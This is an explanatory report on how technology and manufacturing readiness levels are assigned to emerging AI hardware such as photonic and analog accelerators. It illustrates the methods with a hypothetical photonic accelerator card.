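# Technology and manufacturing readiness levels for photonic, analog, neuromorphic and quantum AI hardware

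## What readiness levels are and why new AI hardware is rated with them

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a number from 1 to 9 that describes how closely the tests a technology has passed resemble real use. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic physical principle, and at level 9, the finished system has worked successfully in operation. NASA devised the scale for spacecraft, and governments, companies and research funders now apply it in fields from oil drilling to consumer electronics. A companion scale from the US Department of Defense, the manufacturing readiness level (MRL), runs from 1 to 10 and describes how well a producer has shown it can make a product in quantity at the required quality and cost.

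Analysts now use both scales, along with the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle", to describe computers that work differently from today's digital chips: photonic processors, analog in-memory chips, neuromorphic chips and quantum computers. Any of these might one day run AI models, and AI policymakers want to know when.

### From NASA to the Pentagon and Brussels

The idea grew out of a routine safety check. Before a launch, NASA staff hold a flight readiness review to confirm that the vehicle is fit to fly. According to Héder's *From NASA to EU* (2017), a history of the scale, planners of a space station to follow the Apollo program suggested a similar review in 1969 for a much earlier stage, when the question was whether engineers could develop the vehicle at all. A NASA researcher drew up a scale of seven levels in 1974, but nobody formally defined them until 1989, as GAO's *Technology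 Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) notes. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programs for the US Congress.)

The 1989 paper by Stanley Sadin, Frederick Povinelli and Robert Rosen of NASA followed a change in how the agency developed technology. Large missions such as Apollo had commissioned the technology they required, but a new policy let researchers develop some technologies before any mission had asked for them. Mission managers then needed a way to judge the technologies available. Handoffs from researchers to missions had often failed. NASA's management compared the failures with the successes and found that the successful projects had brought their technology close to flight readiness before handing it over.

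NASA also set different minimum levels for different kinds of component, a distinction later users mostly dropped. Electronic circuits could fly after ground tests in a simulated environment (level 5), while a propulsion system needed at least level 6 and preferably level 7.

John Mankins, also of NASA, added two levels to the top of the scale in the late 1980s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a white paper, is the standard account of the full scale. It gives each of the nine levels a description, an example and a typical cost. The cost multiplies from level 3 to 4 and again from 4 to 5, and it usually peaks at level 8. Mankins also wrote that an upgrade does not automatically keep the level of the system it replaces. For example, a new engine for an existing reusable launcher starts at a lower level. By the same reasoning, a new chip does not start at level 9, even if the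 previous generation sold well.

Auditors introduced the scale to defense. In 1999 the Department of Defense was planning a 40 percent increase in funds for new weapons, although earlier programs such as the Comanche helicopter had taken about twice the expected time and money. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to investigate, and GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) examined how the maturity of a technology affects the product built around it. The auditors rated the technologies themselves, using NASA's levels. According to Héder's summary, they found that the department had taken on technologies anywhere from level 2 to level 9, and that maturing the less mature ones had caused most of the extra cost and delay. GAO wanted key technologies at level 7 before the department committed to developing a weapon. The department adopted the scale but tolerated more risk. Its *Technology Readiness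 Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2003) treats level 6 as the normal minimum for starting system development and level 7 as preferable.

*Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports that the department required TRLs in all new procurement programs from 2001. In support of the practice, it cites a study of 62 defense programs. Programs whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. The others ran 20 months late on average, and their development costs grew by 32 percent. Low readiness levels were thus associated with overruns, but the study doesn't establish how much of the overrun immaturity caused, because the most ambitious programs probably rely on the least mature technology and would be hard to manage anyway.

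NASA had used the scale among its own teams, who shared one way of assessing technology, while the Pentagon used it to decide what to buy from outside contractors. The European Union made it a condition of research funding. In 2011 an expert group drawn from large industries recommended the scale for all EU research and development. It worried that Europe did well in basic research but failed to turn the results into products. The group's remit covered six "key enabling technologies", including photonics and microelectronics, which include some of the hardware in this report. Héder dates the Commission's continuing use of the scale to 2014, when the Horizon 2020 program began to set starting and target levels for many of its projects; EURAXESS, the EU's information service for researchers, gives 2012. The Commission's draft plan for 2026 and 2027, *Horizon Europe* (2025), still describes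 its digital and industrial investments as spread across different readiness levels.

Héder objects that the EU adopted the numbers without the assessment procedures. NASA and the Pentagon had written guidelines and used assessors from outside the development team. In EU projects the level is self-declared, as EURAXESS itself points out, so applicants whose eligibility depends on a level have an incentive to claim it. EARTO, the association of European research and technology organisations, also calls for an adapted scale in *The TRL Scale as a R&I Policy Tool*, arguing that innovation involves feedback between stages, which a one-way scale leaves out.

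Héder also objects that computing environments change, whereas a part proven in space remains proven because space stays the same from one decade to the next. SHA-1, a widely used method for making digital fingerprints of files, was sound when it appeared in the 1990s. By 2015, SHA-1 itself had not changed, but computers had changed enough that an attacker could have forged a fingerprint with roughly $100,000 of rented cloud computing. Héder concludes that a readiness level for an information technology means little unless it comes with an environment and a date. This is especially true of AI hardware, because the models that a data center has to run change from year to year.

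### The nine levels

Each step up the scale requires a test with more realistic hardware, closer integration with the rest of the system, or more realistic surroundings. In the definitions, a breadboard is a rough assembly of parts on a laboratory bench. A relevant environment reproduces the stresses of real use that matter most for the technology, and an operational environment is the real place of use. The table follows Mankins's wording but replaces his references to space and flight with general terms, much as Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, does in its *Technology Readiness Level (TRL) Scale*. The examples trace an imaginary chip that stores numbers as electrical conductances and multiplies them where they are stored.

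| TRL | Definition | Example from computer hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Physicists report a material whose conductance they can set and which then holds its value |
| 2 | Technology concept or application formulated | Engineers propose to store the weights of a neural network as conductances |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | A few memory cells in a laboratory multiply numbers as the theory predicts |
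| 4 | Component or breadboard validation in a laboratory | A small array, wired to bench instruments, runs a simple image classifier |
| 5 | Component or breadboard validation in a relevant environment | The array and its supporting circuits run realistic AI workloads at server temperatures |
| 6 | System model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | A prototype accelerator card runs a representative language model in a test server |
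| 7 | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment | Near-full-scale prototypes handle live jobs in a working data center |
| 8 | Actual system completed and qualified through test and demonstration | The final card and its software pass every qualification test |
| 9 | Actual system proven through successful operations | Data centers run the card on customers' work, and it performs as required |

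The Pentagon's deskbook traces a real device through the same levels, using a gyroscope that senses rotation with laser light and is now part of an artillery rocket's guidance system. The invention of the gas laser counts as level 1 and the theory of a ring-shaped laser gyroscope as level 2. At level 3, researchers showed that the ring laser could sense rotation, and at level 4, a measuring unit built on it worked under heat, shock and vibration. Levels 5 and 6 were tests in a simulation facility, first of the guidance components and then of a flight-ready set. A missile first flew at level 7. The deskbook's pictures date the early laser work to about 1960, a ring laser gyroscope to about 1975 and a measuring unit to about 1990.

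The steps between readiness levels are unequal, so a technology at level 6 of 9 is not two thirds of the way to completion. Héder cites a chief scientist at Boeing who reviewed the company's projects in 2008 and concluded that most reach level 6 before the company has committed a tenth of the total funds.

### Production and expectations

The TRL scale ends at a working system, which was often enough for NASA because the agency may build only one of a thing. A weapons buyer wants hundreds, and the operator of a large AI data center wants tens of thousands. Manufacturing readiness levels (MRLs) rate how ready a technology is to be produced in such quantities. GAO's *Best Practices* (2010) traced billions of dollars of cost growth to manufacturing problems that programs had left unresolved until they moved from development to production. A joint group from the Pentagon and industry began developing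 MRLs in 2004, and the Pentagon introduced them a year later. The ten levels run roughly parallel to the TRLs, from early ideas about how to make something to full-rate production. At each level, assessors look at matters such as materials, suppliers, process control, cost and workforce skills. For a chip, much depends on yield, the share of manufactured units that meet specifications. The scale remains in use, and the Pentagon issued a new handbook for it in 2025, which DSIAC's *New Release* (2025) recommends to project managers and engineers.

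Gartner's hype cycle plots expectations of a technology over time. The curve climbs to a peak of enthusiasm, falls into disappointment and then rises more gently toward routine use. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgment, and its position doesn't measure how far it has been tested or whether it can be manufactured. A striking announcement can push a technology toward the peak within weeks, but its TRL will not change unless the announcement reports a more realistic test than any before.

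The three instruments therefore measure different things: tests passed, production proven, and expectations. MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), a guide from a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, describes the TRL as a measure of whether a technology has been shown to work under mission conditions, and the MRL as a measure of whether someone can produce it at the relevant cost, scale and schedule. Neither level can be fully inferred from the other. A laboratory may get one hand-built optical computer to run a real workload while discarding nine in ten of the chips it makes. Public excitement about that computer would not be evidence for either level, though an investor or a minister who sees all three on one slide can easily mistake them for a single measure of progress.

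### Four kinds of hardware

New AI hardware is compared with the graphics processing unit (GPU), the digital chip on which most AI now runs. A GPU represents numbers as strings of bits and does arithmetic by switching transistors on and off. Neural networks require a great deal of matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies long lists of numbers together and adds up the results. Much of the energy goes into moving those numbers between memory and the circuits that multiply them.

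*Photonic processors* do part of this arithmetic with light. The chip encodes numbers in the strength or phase of light waves, and optical components scale and combine the waves, so a matrix multiplication takes place as the light passes through. GESDA's *Unconventional Computing*, a survey by a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, says light should bring savings because it meets no electrical resistance and can carry data at many frequencies at once. It also says optical parts are unlikely ever to shrink to the size of transistors because of the wavelength of light.

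*Analog in-memory chips* store a neural network's weights as physical quantities, such as the conductance of a memory cell. When the chip applies a voltage to a cell, the resulting current equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The chip therefore multiplies where the weights are stored, which saves the time and energy of fetching them.

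*Neuromorphic chips* imitate nervous systems. Their artificial neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses and stay mostly idle when the input does not change, which can save considerable energy on tasks such as monitoring a still scene. Intel's Hala Point system combines 1,152 of these chips to emulate up to 1.15 billion neurons. However, GESDA finds that neuromorphic systems still perform significantly worse than conventional deep learning, partly because they lack efficient training methods.

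*Quantum computers* use quantum states that can combine 0 and 1, and their programs are designed so that wrong answers cancel out. The hope is that they will need far fewer steps, but this is possible only for problems that have a suitable quantum algorithm. Quantum states are fragile, so long calculations need a fault-tolerant quantum computer, which corrects its errors fast enough to keep going.

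### Why AI policy wants ratings

Governments regulate AI partly through hardware, because chips are physical goods that officials can count, license or stop at a border. Export controls sort chips largely by their digital performance, and some AI laws impose duties on models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. These rules work only if computation can be counted in digital steps. In an analog or photonic chip, a whole matrix multiplication may be one physical event, with a precision that depends on noise. In a neuromorphic chip, the amount of work varies with the input. If such hardware became good enough to train or serve a leading model, officials would have to decide what to count before they could apply similar rules to it.

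If regulators act too late, a developer could assemble a great deal of computing power that the rules don't cover, but acting too early burdens a small research field and uses scarce expertise on machines that may never leave the laboratory. Regulators also hear confident forecasts, such as the prediction in GESDA's survey that photonic hardware will be in mainstream AI use within five years. The survey cites two startups' processors as a sign that the technology is on the cusp of commercial breakout. An official with no background in optics cannot check such a claim from first principles, but can ask which tests those processors have passed, under what conditions, and how many working units anyone has made.

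Readiness levels appeal to policymakers mainly because they provide a common vocabulary for those questions. GAO's guide describes an assessment as a judgment of maturity at one point in time, and warns that it neither assigns a level of risk to a project nor measures whether the project can meet its cost, schedule or performance goals. A level alone does not predict when a technology will be ready, so officials who want a date have to combine it with evidence about how long similar technologies took to reach the remaining levels, and how many never did.

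## Assigning a technology readiness level

A technology readiness assessment gathers evidence about a technology and assigns it a level. GAO's guide divides the work into five steps: write a plan and choose a team, identify the critical technologies, assess them, report the results, and use the findings. NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide*, by Kimmel, Beauchamp and colleagues (2020), explains in more detail what makes a test realistic. Both agencies had spacecraft, weapons and industrial plants in mind, so each step needs some adapting for computers.

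A hypothetical photonic accelerator card, which plugs into a server as a GPU does, serves as an example. A laser supplies the light. An array of modulators encodes numbers in the light, and detectors convert the result into electric currents. Data converters translate between these analog signals and the server's digital numbers. The packaging joins the laser, optical chip and electronics, and keeps them aligned and cool. A compiler translates a neural network into instructions the card can carry out.

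### The plan, the team and the reference task

The plan records who will use the assessment and for what decision, which definitions apply, how much evidence each level requires, and what happens when team members disagree. GAO recommends a team of three to five experts, normally from outside the program being assessed. For the card, the team needs people who know optical chips, server hardware and large AI models, because optics specialists alone could not judge the compiler. Photonic computing is a small field, so many qualified people may have ties to a developer. Where independent experts are scarce, GAO suggests having a separate board review the team's methods and conclusions.

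For a computer, the plan must also specify a reference task, the use for which the team rates the hardware. A gyroscope only has to measure rotation, but a processor may run anything from a small network that spots faulty bottles on a conveyor belt to a frontier language model spread over thousands of accelerator cards. For AI policy, the reference task is training a frontier model in a data center or serving it (running the finished model for users). The plan should choose one, because training usually needs more precise arithmetic than serving, as well as constant updates to the model's weights.

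The choice of application affects the rating more than any other choice. Suppose that prototypes of an AI accelerator card have sorted bottles in a customer's factory for several months. The network is small and never changes, so engineers could fit it to the card by hand, and each error affects only one bottle. The card earns a niche rating of 7 because all its parts have worked together in the real place of use. The same card has a frontier rating of 4, for serving a frontier model, because the compiler has never run a whole model on it. A maker who advertises "TRL 7" is correct about bottle sorting, but a policymaker who applies that rating to frontier AI overestimates the card's readiness by three levels.

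The relevant environment matters almost as much. For information technology, GAO distinguishes physical, logical, data and security environments, and each has a counterpart in a data center:

- The physical environment includes the heat of neighboring processors, which matters to the card because temperature changes the way optical components behave.
- The logical environment consists of the drivers, operating system and serving software, along with the links to other cards.
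- The data environment covers the size of the model, its number formats, the length of its inputs and the response time users expect.
- The security environment includes attackers and the barriers that keep one customer's job away from another's.

A developer may put the card in a server rack in an air-conditioned laboratory, run one small model on it and call the rack a relevant environment. This test reproduces part of the physical environment but little else on GAO's list. GAO also notes that organizations use terms such as "simulated" and "relevant" environment differently, so the plan has to describe the conditions in full and should name the model and the date.

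### Choosing the critical technologies

GAO defines a technology as critical if it is new or used in a new way and the system needs it to meet performance requirements within the planned cost and schedule. Assessors usually start from a work breakdown structure, a tree diagram of everything in the product, and answer two sets of questions about each part. The technical questions are whether the part is new or modified, must exceed its demonstrated capability, will operate in an unfamiliar environment, or might interfere with neighboring parts. The programmatic questions include whether a poor understanding of the part could affect cost, schedule or performance. A part that gets at least one "yes" in each set goes on the initial list of critical technologies.

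The card's circuit board, fan and server connector come off the list after the technical questions. The laser stays on, even though telecommunications companies have used similar lasers for decades, because flickers in its brightness cause arithmetic errors on this card. Data converters are also familiar products, but they stay on because the card needs many of them, and they must be fast, precise and economical at once.

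Critical technologies are easy to overlook when they are familiar. In 2002 GAO found that the Army had missed some in the Crusader artillery system, partly because it had worked with them for so long. The Navy also left several off the list in its 2015 assessment of the $126 billion Columbia-class submarine program, and so told Congress that the program carried less risk than it did. But listing too many technologies draws money and attention away from those that most need work.

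NASA's guide covers only hardware, while GAO's also includes any software needed to demonstrate a critical technology's function. Beauchamp and Frerking (2023), in *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide*, explain that NASA dropped software levels, which were not standard among software engineers. GAO's approach is better for AI accelerators, because without a working compiler a chip can run only what its designers have programmed by hand. An assessor who left the compiler off the card's list would arrive at level 5 instead of 4.

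GAO also tells assessors to name technologies rather than functions. An assessor would therefore list "modulator and detector array", which can be tested on a bench, instead of "optical matrix multiplication", which several parts perform together.

### What counts as evidence

In the third step, the team agrees with the developer on what evidence would be sufficient, examines the test reports, and interviews the people who ran the tests. It then assigns a level, asks for more information, or concludes that the tests cannot support any level.

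A technology's readiness level depends largely on how closely the tested object resembles the product. NASA distinguishes between breadboards, brassboards and prototypes, in order of increasing fidelity. A brassboard uses as much of the final design as possible and can operate in simulated conditions of use. A prototype has the form and function of the product at a representative scale. For an optical accelerator card, a breadboard would be an optical chip with a separate laser and laboratory instruments supplying the signals. A brassboard would put the chip, laser and converters on one board, and a prototype would fit into a server slot.

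From level 3 to level 8, NASA also requires the documented results to agree with predictions. This requirement is especially useful for hardware that computes with analog signals. A team may get surprisingly good accuracy on a small network, but if it cannot explain the chip's errors there, it has no basis for estimating them on a model a thousand times larger.

Beauchamp and Frerking trace one computing system, terrain-relative navigation, through the whole scale. It compares a descending spacecraft's camera images with maps to work out where the spacecraft is. Engineers reached level 4 in 2007 by running the algorithms on data recorded during an earlier rocket flight. They reached level 5 in 2013 with a system on prototype computing hardware that processed the images in real time. In 2015 they reached level 6 by testing it on a helicopter and level 7 by using it to steer a landing rocket,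 and in 2021 it guided a rover's descent to Mars. AI chip developers often measure a small chip, put its errors into a software simulation, and report how accurately a large model would run. This resembles the 2007 test, so by the same standard it supports level 4 at most.

Neither guide sets thresholds for AI accelerators. The table adapts their criteria, and its figures are suggestions that a team should adjust in its plan.

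| TRL | What runs | Accuracy | Operation | Who measures or uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A small but complete network, with the new chip on a bench doing its share of the arithmetic; for a compiler, a full-size model on a simulated card | Compared with the same network on a digital chip | Hours, with a list of parts likely to wear out or drift | The developer, who discloses the method |
| 5 | A complete, scaled-down model of the same type as the reference task, on a realistic board at server temperatures | Within a margin fixed in advance, over repeated runs on several chips | Hundreds of hours, with measurements of drift and failures | The developer, with outside experts checking the raw data |
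| 6 | A whole representative model, from input to output, on a near-final card in a test server | Within the margin on public tests, without retuning for each one | At least 1,000 hours, including tests that speed up aging | An independent laboratory, which repeats the speed, accuracy and energy measurements |
| 7 | Current production models on linked prototypes in a working data center | No loss that users would notice | Months of live or copied traffic | The data center's operator |
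| 9 | Customers' own models, including some the maker has never seen | As promised in the contract | A year or more, with records of failures and repairs | Paying customers with no stake in the maker |

The table leaves out level 8, the stage of final qualification, by which the life tests must be complete.

The table requires whole models because errors can accumulate. A neural network passes its numbers through dozens of layers, and a small analog error in one layer becomes part of the input to the next. Good accuracy on a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the final answer will be accurate. The level 4 entry for compilers reflects a stricter standard for software. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a set of definitions from NASA's Earth science office, allows representative data at level 3 but requires full-scale problems or data sets at level 4.

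The hours of operation follow Beauchamp and Frerking's schedule for lifetime. Developers identify the parts that limit a product's life at level 4, test how those parts fail at level 5, and show at level 6 that the technology withstands those failure mechanisms. For level 7, an operator can avoid risking customers' work by running the new equipment alongside the old, which NASA calls "shadow mode". The data center would copy users' requests to the new cards while its GPUs kept supplying the answers.

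An optical chip may use very little power while its laser, converters and cooling use a lot, so energy measurements should cover everything the server needs to run the model.

### From five ratings to one

Suppose the team finds the following evidence about the card, judged against serving a frontier model:

| Critical technology | Best evidence | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Laser source | Prototype network equipment uses the same laser in a working data center | 7 |
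| Modulator and detector array | A prototype array in a test server has multiplied matrices of realistic size, and an outside laboratory has confirmed the results | 6 |
| Data converters | The same prototype network equipment uses them | 7 |
| Packaging | A realistic assembly has stayed aligned at server temperatures for several hundred hours | 5 |
| Compiler | It has translated a full-size language model, but only for a simulated card | 4 |

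Under GAO's rule that a group of technologies takes the lowest level among its members, not the average, the card is at level 4. Averaging the levels would give 5.8, which rounds to 6, the level at which NASA and the Pentagon normally let a technology into a development program.

The mean is wrong here because it lets one part make up for another, while the card needs all five technologies at once to serve a model. A better laser does not help if the compiler cannot yet run the model. A mean is also easy to inflate. If the maker persuaded the team to add the circuit board, fan and connector to the list, all at level 9, the mean would rise to 7.0 and the minimum would stay at 4, although the card had not changed.

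A mean also treats the steps between levels as equal, which they are not. *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox* (Bakke and Haskins, 2018) shows the effect using a scale by Conrow that spaces the levels according to the resources they take. On that scale, levels 4 to 8 are worth 1.14, 1.97, 2.74, 4.26 and 6.81. The paper compares six technologies all at level 6 with a mixed set at levels 4, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 8. Both sets average 6 on the ordinary scale. On Conrow's scale the uniform set averages 2.7 and the mixed set 3.4, so the mixed set looks more mature, yet earlier research had found it more likely to run late. Conrow's weights would give the example card an average of 2.87, slightly above level 6. The mean therefore depends on how the levels are spaced, but the lowest-rated part is the same under any spacing.

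Some evidence suggests that the least mature part matters in practice. Bakke and Haskins cite a study by Dacus that measured how far each project's least mature technology fell short of level 8. Projects within a recommended limit of three levels ran an average of 7.7 months late and 3.2 percent over cost, while those that exceeded it ran 31.2 months late and 35.5 percent over. The card's shortfall is four levels, one more than the recommended limit. The comparison doesn't prove that immaturity caused the delays, but averaging the readiness levels of each project's parts would have hidden the difference between a project with one very immature part and a project with none.

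The ratings of the stronger parts are open to dispute. Beauchamp and Frerking cap a component tested in isolation at level 5, and a strict assessor might not accept use in network equipment as a test of parts meant for computing. If the laser, array and converters all dropped to level 5, the mean would fall from 5.8 to 4.8, but the card would still be at level 4.

A rating of 4 is also an upper limit, and finishing the compiler would not automatically raise the card to the level of its next weakest part, because the parts may fail in combination. Under Beauchamp and Frerking's rules, a system reaches level 6 if engineers demonstrate the whole system by test, or if all its new parts have reached level 5 against the system's requirements and analysis shows that the connections between them are routine and that no new behavior appears when they work together. The card would need the whole-system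 test, because its connections between light and electronics are new and errors build up across the system.

The weakest-part rule does not show how much work remains. Bakke and Haskins point out that one part may need only a few simple tests to move from level 3 to level 5, while another may be stuck for years. Some assessors therefore add separate scales for difficulty and integration.

### Reporting the rating and using it

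In GAO's fourth step, the team writes a report that gives a level for each critical technology, cites the supporting test documents by chapter or page, and explains why other technologies were left off the list. The program's managers check the facts and respond in writing. If they disagree with a rating, the report includes their reasons and evidence alongside the team's.

For a computer, the report also needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. It should give the card version, model, number format and input length, and say which operations ran on the new chip and which ran on an ordinary processor. This last detail is easy to omit, but it can change what a result means. If the card ran one layer of a language model and a GPU ran the rest, the headline "photonic card runs language model" would be literally defensible, but the result would support a much lower readiness level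 than readers might assume.

In the fifth step, the people who asked for the assessment use it to make the decision named in the plan. The options GAO lists for an immature part include switching to an alternative technology and drawing up a plan to mature the existing one. GAO considers it unacceptable to carry on and assume that the part will mature on schedule. For the card, a plan would concentrate on the compiler, because more laser tests would not raise the rating. The next compiler test is to run a complete model on a real board.

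Experts GAO consulted thought a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how quickly the technology changes. AI hardware probably belongs at the short end, because the reference task changes along with the hardware. Ratings can also go down. When the US government began developing its National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System, only one of 14 critical technologies was mature, and further testing showed that another was less mature than the program had believed.

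### How assessments go wrong

The fullest evidence on the practical problems comes from Olechowski and colleagues, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They interviewed employees of seven organizations, including NASA, the oil company BP, the aircraft maker Bombardier and the consumer electronics teams at Google's X division. They sorted the complaints into 15 challenges under three headings: the complexity of systems, planning and review, and the validity of the assessment. *Technology readiness levels: Shortcomings and improvement opportunities* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020) reports 19 interviews and combines them with a survey that ranked the challenges.

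*A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016) describes the survey's design and full results. The survey went to about 5,370 members of the International Council on Systems Engineering, a professional association, and to some online groups. The researchers received 190 responses, of which 167 were usable and 113 were complete enough for the ranking. Each respondent saw 15 sets of five challenges and picked the most and least critical in each set. A challenge's score is the number of times a person picked it as most critical minus the number of times they picked it as least critical, so it can range from −5 to 5.

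| Rank | Challenge | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrating components into a system | 1.83 |
| 2 | Maturity of the interfaces between components | 1.47 |
| 3 | Changed components or environment | 1.30 |
| 4 | Overall maturity of the system | 0.88 |
| 9 | Subjectivity of the assessment | 0.15 |
| 15 | Visual presentation of the results | −2.67 |

The top four all concern how parts behave together or in new surroundings. In the interviews, a BP manager with 18 years in the industry blamed many of the big mistakes on poorly managed interfaces, and an oil and gas consultant said that pieces of equipment often need several rounds of changes before they work together. The example card is likely to have the same problems, since light must pass from fiber to chip and a compiler must allow for errors in the optical array.

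Subjectivity's ninth-place ranking is weak evidence that ratings are objective. Opinion was divided, with respondents calling it the most critical challenge 123 times and the least critical 106 times, and the scores in the middle of the ranking are too close to distinguish. Fewer than 4 percent of the invited members must have answered, and 61 percent of respondents worked in aerospace or defense, where assessors have had decades of practice. The survey also measured users' concerns, and people who assign ratings may not notice their own bias.

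Bakke and Haskins tested how well people apply the scale. They gave a few dozen people in product development 18 typical descriptions and asked which level each belonged to, without letting them look up the definitions. Levels 1 and 9 got the most correct answers, at 57 percent, and levels 5, 6 and 7 caused the most confusion. Most participants knew little about the scale, so the result applies better to casual users than to trained assessors. But the published definitions also differ. Bakke and Haskins compared definitions from agencies, companies and researchers and found that they varied most at level 5.

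They also report a 2009 exercise by Robinson and colleagues in which technology developers and managers received the same data, and their ratings differed by three levels. Much of the dispute was about the relevant environment. Developers tended to think testing in real conditions was too expensive, while managers thought simulations were too crude. If assessors disagreed as much about the example card, some would put it at level 4 (a laboratory bench) and others at level 7 (a working data center). Townes, who piloted a modified scale in *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, concludes that nobody has thoroughly validated NASA's original. One person's rating is therefore best read as an opinion that could be off by a level or more in either direction.

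Some of the disagreement has a predictable direction. According to Beauchamp and Frerking, technologists tend to overestimate readiness, while flight project managers are too risk-averse. GAO adds that contractors may be overly optimistic before they win a contract, and it has heard anecdotal reports of program managers influencing ratings under budget or schedule pressure. Hardware startups that need another round of investment and EU grant applicants who declare their own levels also have an incentive to overstate readiness.

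Independent teams are the standard way to remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but they still depend on the developer for most of their data. There is also little proof that formal assessments improve results. Olechowski and colleagues cite research by Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi that found no significant correlation between conducting a formal assessment and either system quality or program performance. This may be because difficult programs receive more assessments, or because managers read the findings and proceed anyway. Standard questionnaires called TRL calculators make ratings more repeatable, but some of GAO's experts worry that they encourage box-checking. A chatbot that assigns a level from published descriptions has even less information than an independent team, since it cannot inspect the hardware or question the people who tested it.

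### Recognizing an unsupported rating

Most readers of a rating will never see the test reports, but they can often tell from a press release or slide that the evidence is missing. Several signs should make them doubtful:

- The rating names no task, environment or date. "TRL 7" may refer to bottles, and it may be two years old.
- It covers a whole field, as in "photonic computing is at TRL 6". Assessors rate particular equipment; Leete, Romero and colleagues, in *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions*, for example, describe assessments of fourteen individual instruments.
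- It has a decimal point, which usually means that someone has averaged the parts.
- There is no list of critical technologies, or the list contains no software.
- The accuracy figures come from a simulation, or from one layer of a model.
- The energy figure covers the optical or analog chip but leaves out the converters, memory and cooling.
- The only source for a level of 6 or above is the developer, an investor or a funder.
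- A claim of level 9 relies on evaluation kits, pilot projects or announced partnerships. A pilot in a working data center can support level 7, but level 9 requires customers who depend on the product for their ordinary work.

Any of these may have an innocent explanation, since companies keep some test data confidential for commercial reasons. A reader can ask the developer what the largest complete model run on the hardware was, where and for how long it ran, and who outside the company measured the result. If the developer will not answer, the reader should assign only the level that the public evidence supports.

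## Assigning a manufacturing readiness level

A technology readiness level can be based on a single working unit. Engineers could build one accelerator card by hand, replacing faulty parts until it worked, and reach TRL 6 without being able to fill an order for 20,000. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) lists questions that a TRL does not cover, including whether a factory can make the product at the required rate, what each unit will cost, and how long key materials take to arrive. A manufacturing readiness assessment gathers evidence on these questions.

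The plan for a manufacturing readiness assessment must specify a quantity, a unit cost and a date, much as the plan for a TRL assessment specifies a reference task. A company that builds 20 cards a month may be fully ready to supply bottling plants but far from ready to supply frontier data centers. For the hypothetical photonic card, the assumed target is 20,000 cards a year.

### The ten levels

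The table paraphrases the Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions*. The third column gives the TRL that a product should normally have at each MRL. These TRLs come from the detailed criteria in GAO's *DOD Can Achieve Better Outcomes by Standardizing the Way Manufacturing Risks Are Managed* (2010). They match the definitions except at MRL 9, where the criteria list TRL 8 and the definitions list TRL 9.

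| MRL | What the producer has done | Expected TRL | Example from the photonic card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identified basic implications for manufacturing | 1 | Researchers note that the optical effect occurs in silicon, which chip factories already use |
| 2 | Identified a way to make it | 2 | Engineers outline how a silicon process could form the modulators |
| 3 | Proved the manufacturing concept by experiment | 3 | A university clean room makes a few modulators and measures how much they vary |
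| 4 | Made the technology in a laboratory | 4 | Specialists assemble working cards by hand |
| 5 | Made prototype components in a production-relevant environment | 5 | A packaging company attaches lasers to optical chips on shop-floor machines |
| 6 | Made a prototype system in a production-relevant environment | 6 | Suppliers build whole cards, and the maker compares the yield with its targets |
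| 7 | Made systems or components in a production-representative environment | 7 | Factory operators build cards from written instructions, without the laboratory's help |
| 8 | Proved a pilot line and prepared for low-rate production | 7 | The pilot line meets its targets for yield and speed |
| 9 | Proved low-rate production and prepared for full rate | 8 or 9 | The factory ships a few hundred cards a month at the planned cost |
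| 10 | Proved full-rate production and kept improving it | 9 | The factory ships 20,000 cards a year and continues to cut costs |

The middle levels differ mainly in how closely the production environment resembles a factory. A production-relevant environment has some of a factory's staff, tools and facilities and relies on the laboratory as little as possible. In a production-representative environment, factory staff use factory equipment wherever they can and don't rely on the laboratory at all. A pilot line reproduces everything in the factory that affects the product, including temperature, cleanliness and lighting.

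Manufacturing readiness usually follows technology readiness, because a production process cannot be finalized while the design is still changing. But the Department of Defense does not require a one-to-one match between the two levels, and within a product manufacturing readiness can come first. For example, a chip factory may produce thousands of defect-free optical chips before anyone has shown that they can run a useful AI model.

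The Department of Defense calls the MRLs a "non-linear ordinal scale", so averaging them is as misleading as averaging TRLs.

### Nine kinds of evidence

Assessors sort the evidence into risk areas called threads. GAO lists nine, and each has its own criteria at nearly every level. The current criteria are in the Pentagon's 2025 deskbook. One addition since 2010 concerns cybersecurity. MxD's *Critical Cyber Criteria Added to Manufacturing Readiness Levels* explains that an attacker who gets into a factory's network could degrade its products without anyone noticing.

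The threads need some adapting for chips because many chip companies own no factory. They send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for many customers. The foundry supplies a design kit, a set of rules and component models that describes what its process can make. Other companies may then package and test the chips.

| Thread | What an assessor would ask about an AI chip |
|---|---|
| Technology and industrial base | Which foundries and packaging companies could do the work, and is any of them the only source? |
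| Design | Does the design follow the foundry's design kit, and has it stopped changing? |
| Cost and funding | What does a working card cost at the present yield, and who will pay for the next stage? |
| Materials | Can suppliers deliver enough wafers, lasers and special films that meet specifications? |
| Process capability and control | Do the foundry and packaging steps give consistent results, and what share of units work? |
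| Quality management | Do tests catch faulty chips before assembly, and can engineers trace a failure to its cause? |
| Manufacturing personnel | Can trained factory operators do the work, or only the inventors? |
| Facilities | Are there enough machines to align, package and test the optical parts? |
| Manufacturing management | Does the maker have a complete parts list, a schedule and a plan for each known risk? |

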